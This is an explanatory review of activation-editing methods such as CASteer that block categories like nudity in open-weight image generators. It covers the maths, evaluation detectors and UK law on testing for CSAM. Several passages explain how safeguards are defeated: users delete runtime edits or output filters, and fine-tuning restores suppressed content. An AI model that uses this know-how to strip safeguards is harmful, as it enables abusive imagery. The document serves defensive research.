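# Editing activations to block categories of content in open-weight generative models

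## Activations, open weights and the places where content can be blocked

Activation editing is a method for stopping a generative model from producing a category of content, such as nudity, graphic violence or one artist's style. It changes the model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers that each layer computes between the prompt and the output. If one direction among these vectors corresponds to nudity, a developer can subtract that direction before the vectors reach the next layer, in the hope that the picture will show clothed people. Researchers class the method as a form of concept erasure, which covers any change to a trained model that aims to stop it from producing a given concept.

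Much of the interest comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and change. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 40.6 million images on Civitai, a site where people share open image models and the pictures they make with them. The share flagged as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That flag covers legal adult art as well as abuse, so the share shows how much flagged content people make but is a poor measure of harm.

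### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

Most of the experiments use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture remains. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open-weight image generators. This version runs the process on a compressed form of the image, called the latent, because running it on full pixels takes far more computation.

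In training, an encoder network compresses an image to a latent $z_0$. The training program mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where a higher $t$ means less image and more noise. The main network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives this noisy latent, the noise level $t$ and an encoding $\tau(y)$ of the caption $y$, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared error of that prediction:

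$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2\,\right]$$

Generation runs in the other direction:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word).
2. The program draws a latent of pure noise.
3. The network predicts the noise in the current latent. The program subtracts it to estimate the clean latent, then puts a smaller amount of noise back, which lands the latent at the next, lower noise level.
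4. The program repeats the third step until no noise is left, and a decoder turns the latent into pixels.

The number of repeats varies. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) used 28 steps for Flux.1[dev], a 12-billion-parameter image generator from Black Forest Labs, and 4 for Flux.1[schnell], a version trained to need fewer. Flux is a newer variety of model that uses flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (which way the latent should move, and how fast) instead of the noise. The difference matters little for blocking. As Zheng and colleagues point out, models of both varieties repeatedly apply a small update to the result of the previous one, so a block has to keep working through all the updates.

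The prompt has to enter the network somewhere, and in the design of Rombach and colleagues it enters through cross-attention layers. Each of these layers computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image latent, one vector per patch. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the encoded prompt, one of each per token. The product $QK^{T}$ scores every patch against every token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns each patch's scores into weights that add up to one, and each patch then receives its own weighted average of the value vectors. For a prompt with a cat and a bird, *A-STAR* (2023) shows the weights for each animal's word concentrating on the part of the picture where that animal appears.

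A cross-attention layer outputs a set of activations, one vector per patch. A model with $N$ such layers and $T$ denoising steps produces $N \times T$ of these sets for a single image, and a developer can in principle edit any of them. In *CASteer*, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) edit all of them because, they argue, information from the prompt enters the network only through cross-attention. An edit there acts on what the prompt contributes and can leave the rest of the computation unchanged. They also tried editing the other kinds of layer and found cross-attention the most effective.

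That argument ties the method to one architecture, which newer generators have moved away from. *Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation* (2024) describes how Stable Diffusion 3 joins the text and image tokens into one sequence and passes them through a single shared attention layer in each block. *MorphSIG* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in FLUX.2. These models have no separate cross-attention output to edit, so for Flux.1 Konovalova and colleagues chose to edit the text vectors as they leave certain blocks. Gaintseva and colleagues say they have not tested their own method on models without cross-attention.

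Language models work similarly, but without a denoising loop. A language model passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, uses the last token's vector to compute probabilities for the next token, appends a token and repeats the process. The vectors between the layers are also activations. The image work borrowed the idea of editing activations from language model research. Researchers had found that they could shift a language model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a steering vector as the model ran. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that represents a concept. It is commonly estimated as the average difference between the activations on prompts with the concept and on matching prompts without it.

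### Three places for a block

A developer who wants a category gone can act on the training data, on the model's internals or on the finished output.

Developers can remove examples of the category from the data before training, so that the model has little chance to learn it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reason for starting this early, which is that models learn most of their core knowledge in the first long phase of training and developers find it hard to remove afterwards. However, developers may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and they may then have to train again from scratch. Filtering the training data is also not an option for anyone who starts from a model that somebody else has already trained.

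An output filter is a separate classifier that checks each finished image or text and withholds what it flags. It does not change the generator. Filters that check the prompt before generation are also separate programs, and what follows about output filters applies to them too.

Activation editing belongs to the place in between, along with methods that retrain part of the network. Where a block acts can differ from where it is stored. Zheng and colleagues classify safeguards only by where they are stored. They count some as part of the released weights and all others as external modules, including methods that steer the model from within while it generates. Where a block is stored matters greatly when people download the model, but not when it runs only on a company's own servers.

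### What changes when the weights are public

Casper and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers from universities, nonprofits, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, explain why familiar safeguards become less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights.

The simplest reason to block content inside an open-weight model is that users can switch off any external filter. A hosted service runs its filter on the company's machines, where customers cannot touch it, but a downloaded model's filter runs on the user's own computer and is trivial to disable. Stable Diffusion shipped with a safety filter of this sort.

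Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that had over 3 million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote, because nobody can reach the copies already on other people's disks. For the same reason, nobody can monitor those copies, whereas a company that serves its model over the internet can check who its customers are, look for misuse and close accounts.

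Fine-tuning, the further training of a released model on new data, can restore what a developer suppressed or add what the model never had. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. They say that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a defender can only hope to make the work burdensome. They are not sure even that is achievable, because thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and it is unclear whether finding suitable data slows people down much.

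For this reason, the paper leaves output filters out of its list of safeguards for open models. It counts a safeguard as having "distinct implications" for open weights if the safeguard applies to open releases and users cannot trivially disable it. Users of open models can easily turn output filters off, and closed models use them just as much. The exclusion is a matter of scope, and the paper calls such tools very valuable to release alongside open weights. That seems right, because a business that builds a product on an open model usually has its own reasons to leave the filter on.

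The safeguards that pass fall into five groups: curating the training data, training models to resist tampering (which includes attempts to make them unlearn things), testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing copies afterwards. An activation edit that ends up in the weights would belong to the second group. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten heavily downloaded language and multimodal model families released in 2025 to see which safeguards developers disclose. Six reports mentioned safety-related data curation, if only in a sentence or two, and none mentioned training against tampering. Among image and video generators that earlier studies had linked to deepfakes, only the reports for FLUX and Alibaba's Wan2.x mentioned curating data for safety, and no report mentioned anything from the other four groups. Casper and colleagues note that developers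 may use safeguards they don't report. Because the reports disclose so little, the public evidence on edits of this kind comes mostly from academic experiments on models that other people released.

### What activation editing offers

The first advantage of editing activations is that it takes little computation. Gaintseva and colleagues compute their steering vectors from 50 pairs of prompts for a concrete target such as the cartoon dog Snoopy, and from 210 pairs for an abstract one such as nudity. With a fast version of the image generator SDXL, each pair took 8 seconds on one V100, an older data-centre chip, or about 7 minutes in total for Snoopy and 28 for nudity. Konovalova and colleagues needed 20 pairs for concrete objects and 135 for nudity. Rombach and colleagues put the training of the strongest diffusion models of 2021 at 150 to 1,000 days of V100 time. The comparison is loose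 because the models differ, but a gap of several thousandfold is large enough to allow for that.

The advantage over fine-tuning is smaller. Konovalova and colleagues call fine-tuning-based erasure "prohibitively expensive" on a model the size of Flux, but they compare their method with several fine-tuned versions of that model, so fine-tuning may be merely inconvenient. The prompt pairs take little computing time, but somebody has to write them. Gaintseva and colleagues concede that this takes knowledge of the subject and can introduce the writer's biases.

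The second attraction is that a developer can compute an edit after training is over and add another category later without going back to the training data.

Whether an edit can be released as part of the weights depends on its form. A runtime edit is extra code that changes activations while the model runs. If an edit amounts to a matrix multiplication, a developer can instead multiply that matrix into the model's weights, which makes it a folded edit. Gaintseva and colleagues show how to do this for SDXL. A trained edit changes the weights through further training. Konovalova and colleagues' method is a runtime edit, and they say that it suits hosted services and does not remove the concept from the weights. By the test that Casper and colleagues apply, it belongs with output filters, even though it works inside the network, because anyone who has the files can delete it. A folded edit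 passes the test, at least against someone who leaves the weights alone.

### Three kinds of user

How strong a block looks depends heavily on what the tester may do, so it is worth fixing three kinds of user in advance.

The *prompt-only user* writes prompts and does nothing else. This describes every customer of a hosted service or of a product built on an open model. A hostile user may try hundreds of wordings, but every block the operator installed stays in place.

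The *code-altering user* runs the model on a private machine and can change the program around the weights. This user can remove the output filter, delete a runtime edit or interfere with the activations directly, but leaves the weights as the developer published them. Zheng and colleagues defend against a weaker version of this user, who discards the external modules and then only writes prompts.

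The *weight-changing user* fine-tunes the model or otherwise alters its parameters. Zheng and colleagues exclude this user from their tests on the grounds that retraining can in principle restore any concept that a developer erased or filtered out.

Research on language models usually separates attacks into only two kinds. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) distinguishes attacks through the input from attacks that modify activations or weights, and *TamperBench* (2026) likewise uses "tampering" for both sorts of modification. A finer division is more useful for activation editing, because deleting a few lines of code removes a runtime edit but not one folded into the weights. The earlier paper also points out that testing with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. A good result against prompt-only users is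 therefore weak evidence about users who can edit the code or the weights.

A user who changes the weights may not be hostile. They might, for example, fine-tune an open image model on photographs of the family dog. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even benign fine-tuning can bring back behaviour that a safeguard had suppressed.

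## Defining the category and measuring the unedited model

A developer who edits activations defines the category twice, in the examples used to build the edit and in the detector that counts how often the category still appears. The edit removes whatever the examples have in common. If they are all photographs, oil paintings of nudes may survive, and if they all show women, the edit may change how the model depicts women in general. The detector can miss either mistake because it counts only what it was built to count. A better editing method does not fix a bad definition, so the developer defines the category and records how the unedited model behaves before making the edit.

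### Categories that are easy and hard to define

A named cartoon character is among the easiest categories to define. People agree on whether Snoopy is in a picture, and prompts with and without him are simple to write. But when Gaintseva and colleagues described Mickey Mouse without naming him, models from which two earlier erasure methods had supposedly removed him still drew him. The definition therefore has to cover the figure in the picture, however the user asks for it. Characters such as Pikachu have no established classifier, so *GEM* (2026) detects them by having Google's Gemini model answer a yes-or-no question about each picture.

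People agree on clear cases of nudity but disagree on where to draw the line. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) counted only exposed genitalia and allowed other provocative images. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and the belly. A swimmer on a beach is therefore nude under the second definition but not the first. Schramowski and colleagues add that a nude oil painting may be fine for an adult artist but a problem for a child using the same model, so the right line depends on the product.

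Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) divide hate in images into racism, hate symbols and stereotyping. A symbol may fill only a small corner of the picture, and recognizing a stereotype depends on what the viewer knows. Hate can also appear as written words in an image. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues had four image generators draw offensive words inside pictures, then ran detectors on the results. One detector built for visual scenes caught 6% to 16% of the images, depending on the generator, and another caught 27% to 46%. Software that read the words and classified them as text caught 50% to 91%.

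Edits seem to work less well on a loosely defined category such as hate. Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the steering vectors for seven kinds of inappropriate content and applied the result to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of flagged images fell from 60.2% to 20.7% on sexual prompts, but only from 44.2% to 29.0% on hate prompts. Some of the images still flagged on hate prompts may be false alarms.

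A category made by combining two lawful concepts is harder still. Pictures of children are lawful and so, in most places, is adult nudity, but sexual images of children are a serious crime. If a developer adds a steering vector for children to one for nudity, an activation can score highly against the sum when only one concept is present. The edit would then damage family photographs and life drawings, when the developer wants it to act only if both concepts are present. Estimating a vector for the combination directly would require examples that a developer cannot lawfully make. The practical choice is often to block one of the concepts altogether, most obviously nudity, and accept the loss of lawful pictures. Milder categories can also depend on how concepts combine. Kumar and colleagues point out that the word "penetrating" is ordinary in a picture about computer security and sexual in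 some other settings.

### The I2P prompts

The usual test set for unwanted images is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues released in 2022. They chose 26 keywords to describe seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword they took up to 250 prompts from Lexica, a public collection of users' Stable Diffusion prompts. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained.

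Lexica's search matches a keyword to images regardless of the words in their prompts, so few I2P prompts look offensive, and an automatic toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5% of them. This makes I2P a good test of whether a model produces unwanted content without a plain request for it, but it also means that many of the prompts lead to nothing objectionable. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their detectors flagged 39% of the images. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. If 20% of an edited model's images are flagged, the edit has roughly halved the rate. Calling that model 80% safe would be misleading, because the detectors also passed 61% of the unedited model's images.

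The I2P prompts come from ordinary users of a 2022 model, so a good result on them is weak evidence that the block would stop someone trying to get past it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), an early erasure paper, reused the random seeds that come with the prompts and reported the change from the unedited model, and both practices are worth copying. With the same seed, the two versions of the model start from the same noise, so the differences between their pictures come from the edit.

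### NudeNet, Q16 and the threshold

NudeNet is an open-source detector that looks for body parts and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. The experimenter picks a list of body parts $C$ and a threshold $\tau$, and counts an image $x$ as nude if

$$\max_{c \in C} s_c(x) > \tau$$

where $s_c(x)$ is the score for body part $c$. Imagine a picture in which NudeNet finds a female breast with a score of 0.5 and an armpit with a score of 0.7. If the list leaves out armpits, the picture is nude at a threshold of 0.45 and clean at 0.6. If the list includes armpits, it is nude at 0.6 and clean at 0.8.

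Detection thresholds vary between papers. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses 0.45, *Beyond Text Prompts* uses 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce false positives. *GEM* scores its results at 0.6 but censors its illustrations at 0.2, so an image it counts as safe can still have a black box on it. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) changes the threshold, the list of body parts, and the version of NudeNet between benchmarks to match earlier work, so its results can be compared fairly only within the same table.

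The list of body parts can matter more than the threshold. Gaintseva and colleagues counted 646 exposed body parts in the I2P images from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 342 of them were feet, bellies or armpits. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports that an erasure method called UCE cut total detections by 38% in a different kind of image generator, but nearly all of the fall came from armpits, which went from 485 to 104. Detections of female breasts rose from 283 to 303 and detections of genitalia from 3 to 22, so a reader who saw only the total would wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

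NudeNet also flags images that contain no nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) tested an edited model under two attacks and measured success rates of 19.5% and 30.5% using NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45. A stricter rule, which counted only recognizable explicit anatomy, found no successes in either set. On 83 labelled images, the stricter rule raised no false alarms and missed 4 of 19 real cases. The true success rates may therefore be slightly above zero, but the NudeNet figures are clearly much too high.

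The problem may be worse with newer generators. *TEA* (2026) compared two detectors on the same images, generated by unedited FLUX.1-dev from prompts designed to produce nudity. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of them, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to rate image safety, flagged 11.5%. The suggested reason is that Flux draws skin more realistically and at higher resolution, which sets off a body-part detector like NudeNet. LlavaGuard presumably misses some real cases, so the true rate may lie between the two. The choice of detector alone changes the measured rate about sixfold, as much as many edits do.

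For violence, hate and the other non-sexual categories, researchers commonly use Q16, a general classifier for inappropriate images. It is built on CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. Schramowski and colleagues warn that Q16 flags some unobjectionable pictures. They estimate that its false-positive rate is roughly the same as the 9% of images still flagged overall under their strongest setting, so a model that scores 9% could be producing almost no inappropriate images.

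Baselines also differ between laboratories. For unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, Gaintseva and colleagues report 48.9% inappropriate images, while Schramowski and colleagues report 39%. In the sexual category, the figures are 60.2% and 35%. The model and prompts are the same, so the gap must come from how each group generated and scored the images. A developer therefore has to measure the baseline with the same setup as the edited model, rather than use a figure from another paper.

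### Attack success rate

All of these detector errors affect the attack success rate, which is the share of test attempts in which the blocked content appears. The rule for deciding whether content appears may also vary within one paper. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* counts an artist's style as present if the artist is among a classifier's top ten predictions, but counts a church or a parachute only if it is the top prediction, which makes the style test much easier for a model to fail.

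The word "attack" can mislead, because Chrabąszcz and colleagues use it for plain unsafe prompts with no trickery in them. The unedited generators Z-Image and Infinity had attack success rates of 34% and 32%, so about two thirds of these prompts failed to produce a flagged image. The researchers held out a tenth of their 2,300 prompt pairs for testing. With 230 images, the sampling error on a rate of 34% is about six percentage points either way, and even zero successes would be compatible with a true rate slightly above 1%.

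A low rate can also result from ruined images. One of the linear steering methods that Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried on Infinity reached 0% because it turned the images into near-noise.

### FID and CLIP score

To catch damage like that, researchers test the model on harmless captions, commonly 30,000 of them from COCO, a public dataset of captioned photographs. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the generated pictures with real photographs. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector of features, and the formula compares the two collections of vectors:

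$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features, for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) pictures. Lower values are better. CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, using the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the text, and higher is better. Papers report this on different scales. For unedited models, Gaintseva and colleagues report a score of 31.34 and Chrabąszcz and colleagues report 0.35, while Schramowski and colleagues report a distance of 0.75, for which lower is better.

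FID describes a whole collection of pictures, so it cannot show which ones changed. After Gaintseva and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, its FID improved from 14.04 to 13.02. This probably means that the pictures as a group moved closer to COCO's photographs, which is all that FID measures, rather than that the model got better at drawing. Schramowski and colleagues' strongest setting worsened FID from 14.43 to 18.76, yet in a user study on other prompts, about 64% of judgments rated the altered pictures as good as the originals or better. Because the 64% includes ties, it does not support their conclusion that users slightly preferred the altered pictures, but people clearly saw less damage than the FID suggests.

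A badly drawn picture can still get a high CLIP score if it matches its caption. A larger weakness of both measures is that ordinary captions rarely describe anything close to the blocked category. If an edit against nudity spoiled every picture of a swimmer, the average over 30,000 captions would hardly change.

### Matched pairs and harmless neighbours

The developer therefore also needs matched pairs of prompts to compute the edit and harmless prompts close to the category to test it.

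The two prompts in a pair should differ in the category and in nothing else. Gaintseva and colleagues take a short description, such as a picture of a man, and add the concept at the end. Kumar and colleagues change a single word and then generate two pictures that differ only in that word. Chrabąszcz and colleagues wanted richer scenes, so they built their pairs in stages:

1. They split six broad categories into 23 subcategories, so that no one kind of content would dominate.
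2. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write 100 pairs for each subcategory, with a safe and an unsafe version of the same scene.
3. They turned each prompt into a vector with a separate model and kept only the pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.7.

In one good pair, a hydroponic setup grows lettuce in one version and marijuana in the other. The paper gives the number of pairs as 2,300 both before and after filtering, so it is unclear how many the filter removed. Some pairs that passed the filter differ in more than the category. One pairs a tourist posing in a replica pillory with a bleeding medieval prisoner in a real one. A vector computed from such pairs will encode the historical period as well as the violence.

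The model's own biases can get into the pairs in the same way. Schramowski and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of 50 countries, with prompts that contained only the country's name and the word "body". More than 75% of the images for Japan were explicit, compared with an average of 35%. If the unsafe half of a nudity set mentions Japanese women more often than the safe half does, the edit may suppress depictions of Japanese women, so both halves should name the same people and places.

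Harmless neighbours are subjects that fall just outside the definition of the blocked category. For nudity, these might be swimwear, breastfeeding and medical illustrations. To test the removal of Snoopy, Gaintseva and colleagues chose Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu and a dog, with a legislator as a more distant control, and generated 800 pictures of each. They computed FID between the edited and unedited models' pictures of the same subject. This comparison is more useful here than one with real photographs because it measures what the edit changed. The developer should keep these prompts out of the matched pairs, since otherwise the test shows only that the edit works on the examples used to make it.

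### Why nobody can test for CSAM by generating it

Measuring how often the unedited model produces child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would itself be a crime. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM is already illegal in the UK. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the law stopped companies from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they tried, so they could not find out when a safeguard failed.

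Researchers measure lawful substitutes for the real category. One is adult nudity, tested with prompts that make clear everyone shown is an adult, along with a separate check of how the model draws ordinary clothed children. Another is a harmless combination with the same structure, such as a child wearing glasses, which a study of filtered training data used. Gaussian probing, a method for screening models at the host, generates no pictures. A block that works on adult nudity or on glasses may work less well on the real category, and none of these methods lets a developer without legal authority check.

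The UK has started to create a legal route for testing. The new Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). The Act lets ministers create a "technology testing defence". Under the proposal described in the memorandum, a minister could authorise particular people or organisations to test whether a technology can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. The regulations, which Parliament would have to approve, could set conditions, charge fees and make it an offence to break the conditions. The May 2026 factsheet describes a power to permit testing, not yet a working scheme. Developers still face the old legal risk until regulations are in force and they hold an authorisation under them.

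The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", punishable by up to five years in prison. The government says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. Under the Act's wording, however, a researcher who fine-tuned a model toward CSAM to test whether a block held could have made such a generator. In late August 2026, the official text of the Act marked this offence as not yet in force.

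A UK authorisation would be a defence only to UK offences. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* that national laws differ even on the images themselves. A team working in several countries needs a legal basis in each before it tests anything beyond the substitutes.

### Baseline figures to record before editing

- The share of images flagged on prompts for the category, with the number of images, the seeds, and the detector's name, version and threshold.
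- The same share at two or three other thresholds, and separately for each body part or subcategory.
- The detector's false alarms and misses on a sample of this model's own pictures, labelled by people.
- The share flagged on harmless neighbours, and how often the model draws what the prompt asked for.
- FID and CLIP score on ordinary captions, run twice with different seeds to show how much they vary by chance.
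- For CSAM, the lawful substitutes chosen and the baseline result on each.

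## Computing a direction for the category and removing it

Once a developer has the matched pairs, they can compute an activation edit by averaging and subtracting. CASteer, which Gaintseva and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is a good method to follow in detail because each step is a short formula and they tested many of the choices separately.

### From prompt pairs to a steering vector

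For Snoopy, Gaintseva and colleagues took 50 class names from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and wrote a pair of prompts for each, such as a mud turtle with Snoopy and a mud turtle alone. For nudity, they combined 15 descriptions of people with 14 settings, such as playing guitar, to make 210 pairs. Some of the descriptions ("boys", "girls") can mean children, and the method generates an image from every prompt, so a developer who reuses this recipe for nudity should replace those words with ones that plainly mean adults.

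The computation then runs as follows:

1. The developer generates an image from each prompt. The two images in a pair start from the same random noise.
2. At cross-attention layer $i$ and denoising step $t$, the program records the output vector for every patch of every image. It averages these vectors over patches and pairs, once for the prompts with the concept ($m^{+}_{it}$) and once for the prompts without it ($m^{-}_{it}$).
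3. The program subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length one:

$$v_{it} = m^{+}_{it} - m^{-}_{it}, \qquad s_{it} = \frac{v_{it}}{\|v_{it}\|}$$

The result is a difference-of-means vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two halves share, such as the turtle. Using more pairs shrinks accidental differences but not consistent ones. Gaintseva and colleagues repeated the Snoopy computation with three separate sets for each number of pairs and found that the results changed little beyond about 50 pairs.

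The last step of the published formula mistakenly divides $v$ by its squared length instead of its length. The result has length $1/\|v\|$, but the later steps need a vector of length one. If $v$ is $(2,0)$, the printed formula gives $(0.5,0)$, and an edit meant to remove all of the concept would remove only a quarter of it. If $v$ is $(0.5,0)$, the formula gives $(2,0)$, and the edit would remove four times the intended amount. The mistake is probably in the notation and not in the experiments, because the argument that follows the formula assumes length one, and *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a vector of length one when it restates the method.

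On Stable Diffusion 1.4, each layer has a separate vector for each denoising step. For the larger SDXL, Gaintseva and colleagues computed one vector per layer from SDXL-Turbo, a version that can generate an image in a single step, and applied it at all 30 steps of SDXL. This worked, so the direction for a concept probably changes little between steps, at least in SDXL.

They also give a mathematical reason for editing cross-attention outputs instead of the encoded prompt. A small shift $\delta e$ in the encoded prompt moves the cross-attention outputs by about $G\,\delta e$, where $G$ is a matrix of derivatives. Editing the outputs directly can therefore produce any shift that editing the prompt can. This means the best edit to the outputs is at least as good as the best edit to the prompt, but a difference of means may not come close to that best edit.

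### Subtracting, projecting, reflecting and clipping

Let $c$ be the activation of one image patch. The simplest edit subtracts a fixed amount of the steering vector from every patch:

$$c' = c - \alpha s$$

The trouble is that patches differ. A fixed amount is too little where the picture is about to show Snoopy and too much where it is about to show sky. CASteer measures how much of the concept each patch contains, using the dot product $s \cdot c$, and subtracts in proportion:

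$$c' = c - \beta (s \cdot c)\, s$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is a projection, which sets the component along $s$ to zero. With $\beta = 2$ it is a reflection, which reverses the sign of that component. The clipped form acts only on patches where the dot product is positive:

$$c' = c - \beta \max(s \cdot c,\, 0)\, s$$

A two-dimensional example makes the differences visible. If $s = (1,0)$, the first coordinate measures the concept and the second stands for everything else.

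| Edit | $c = (3,4)$, concept present | $c = (-1,2)$, concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed subtraction, $\alpha = 2$ | $(1,4)$ | $(-3,2)$ |
| Projection, $\beta = 1$ | $(0,4)$ | $(0,2)$ |
| Reflection, $\beta = 2$ | $(-3,4)$ | $(1,2)$ |
| Clipped reflection, $\beta = 2$ | $(-3,4)$ | $(-1,2)$ |

Without clipping, the reflection turns $(-1,2)$ into $(1,2)$, so it adds the concept to a patch that did not have it. Clipping leaves that patch unchanged, but the clipped edit is no longer a matrix multiplication, so a developer cannot fold it into the weights.

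Gaintseva and colleagues tested the fixed subtraction and found it much worse than the proportional edit. On prompts that asked for Snoopy, the fixed subtraction with $\alpha = 2$ lowered a CLIP score for his presence from 78.5 to only 72.7, while the proportional edit lowered it to 45.8. A fixed subtraction of the nudity vector at the same strength also raised FID on ordinary captions from 14.04 to 55.34, while the proportional edit slightly lowered it.

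They chose $\beta = 2$ for all their main experiments because a reflection preserves the length of the activation, as with $(3,4)$ and $(-3,4)$, which both have length 5. They add that reflection leaves all the other information intact, which is true of any $\beta$, since the second coordinate stays at 4 in every row of the table. A better reason is that, in their experiments with clipping, exposed body parts in SDXL's images fell from 282 to 89 at $\beta = 1$ and to 26 at $\beta = 2$.

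Clipping matters at stronger settings because the unclipped edit multiplies the component along $s$ by $1 - \beta$, so at $\beta = 4$ a value of $-1$ becomes $+3$. On SANA, a newer image generator, the unclipped edit left 9 detections at $\beta = 2$ and 21 at $\beta = 4$, while the clipped edit left 2 at both settings. Gaintseva and colleagues suspect that the unclipped edit had started adding nudity to harmless patches.

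The best strength also depends on the model. With clipping, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 4 left SDXL's FID at 13.37 but increased Stable Diffusion 1.4's from 13.02 to 36.54. Even with clipping, raising $\beta$ too far can also increase detections. When Wu and colleagues used the clipped formula with a modified direction on Stable Diffusion 1.4, detections fell from 13 at $\beta = 2$ to 4 at $\beta = 3$, then rose to 16 at $\beta = 4$.

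### Causal representation editing, an earlier version

Before CASteer, *Towards Safe Concept Transfer of Multi-Modal Diffusion via Causal Representation Editing* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the projection step to Kosmos-G, an image generator that accepts pictures as well as words in its prompts. A user can give such a model a Van Gogh painting and ask for a dog in the same style, so a block that checks only for the painter's name would miss the request.

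Their steering vector comes from an example of the unwanted concept. At each step, the program computes the cross-attention output twice with the same queries, once from the user's prompt ($A$) and once from the example ($\tilde{A}$). It then removes the part of $A$ that points along $\tilde{A}$:

$$A' = A - \frac{A^{T}\tilde{A}}{\|\tilde{A}\|^{2}}\,\tilde{A}$$

Here the squared length is correct because $\tilde{A}$ has not been scaled to length one. The formula uses no matching example without the concept, so $\tilde{A}$ also contains whatever the example shares with harmless pictures. CASteer's pairs cancel most of this shared content.

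The edit could spoil harmless requests, so Dong and colleagues trained a classifier for each concept to inspect the user's reference picture. The program applies the edit only if the classifier finds the concept, so a picture the classifier misses gets no edit. CASteer instead uses the sign of the dot product, which requires no training, to decide whether to edit each patch.

The word "causal" in the method's name refers to the choice of denoising steps. Early steps determine a picture's layout and outlines, and later ones its colour and texture, so a given concept may depend on only some of them. To find those steps, the program starts with the edit switched on at every step. It then switches the edit off one step at a time from the beginning until the classifier detects the concept again, and does the same from the end. The number of trials is proportional to the number of steps $T$, whereas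 testing every combination would take $2^{T} - 1$ trials. Dong and colleagues say this cut the editing work by nearly half.

In tests with ten kinds of object, from churches to golf balls, an image classifier recognized the object in 36% of Kosmos-G's pictures before the edit and in none afterwards. For four artistic styles, the average detection rate fell from 33% to 2%. Asking the model in words to leave the style out raised that rate from 33% to 47%. The style results depend somewhat on the classifier. After the edit, one classifier still detected the Disney style in 11% of the pictures and another in 1%. The edit added about 0.2 seconds per image.

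### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Gaintseva and colleagues edited every cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the nudity vector and generated images from the I2P prompts. NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts without the edit, 12 with the edit but no clipping, and 7 with both. Detections of breasts, genitalia and buttocks fell from 304 to 7, so the drop was not limited to parts such as armpits and feet.

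Among the methods compared, AdvUnlearn, which retrains the model against hostile prompts, came fairly close with 23 detections. But it harmed ordinary pictures more, lowering the CLIP score on everyday captions from 31.34 to 28.14, while CASteer with clipping lowered it to 31.09.

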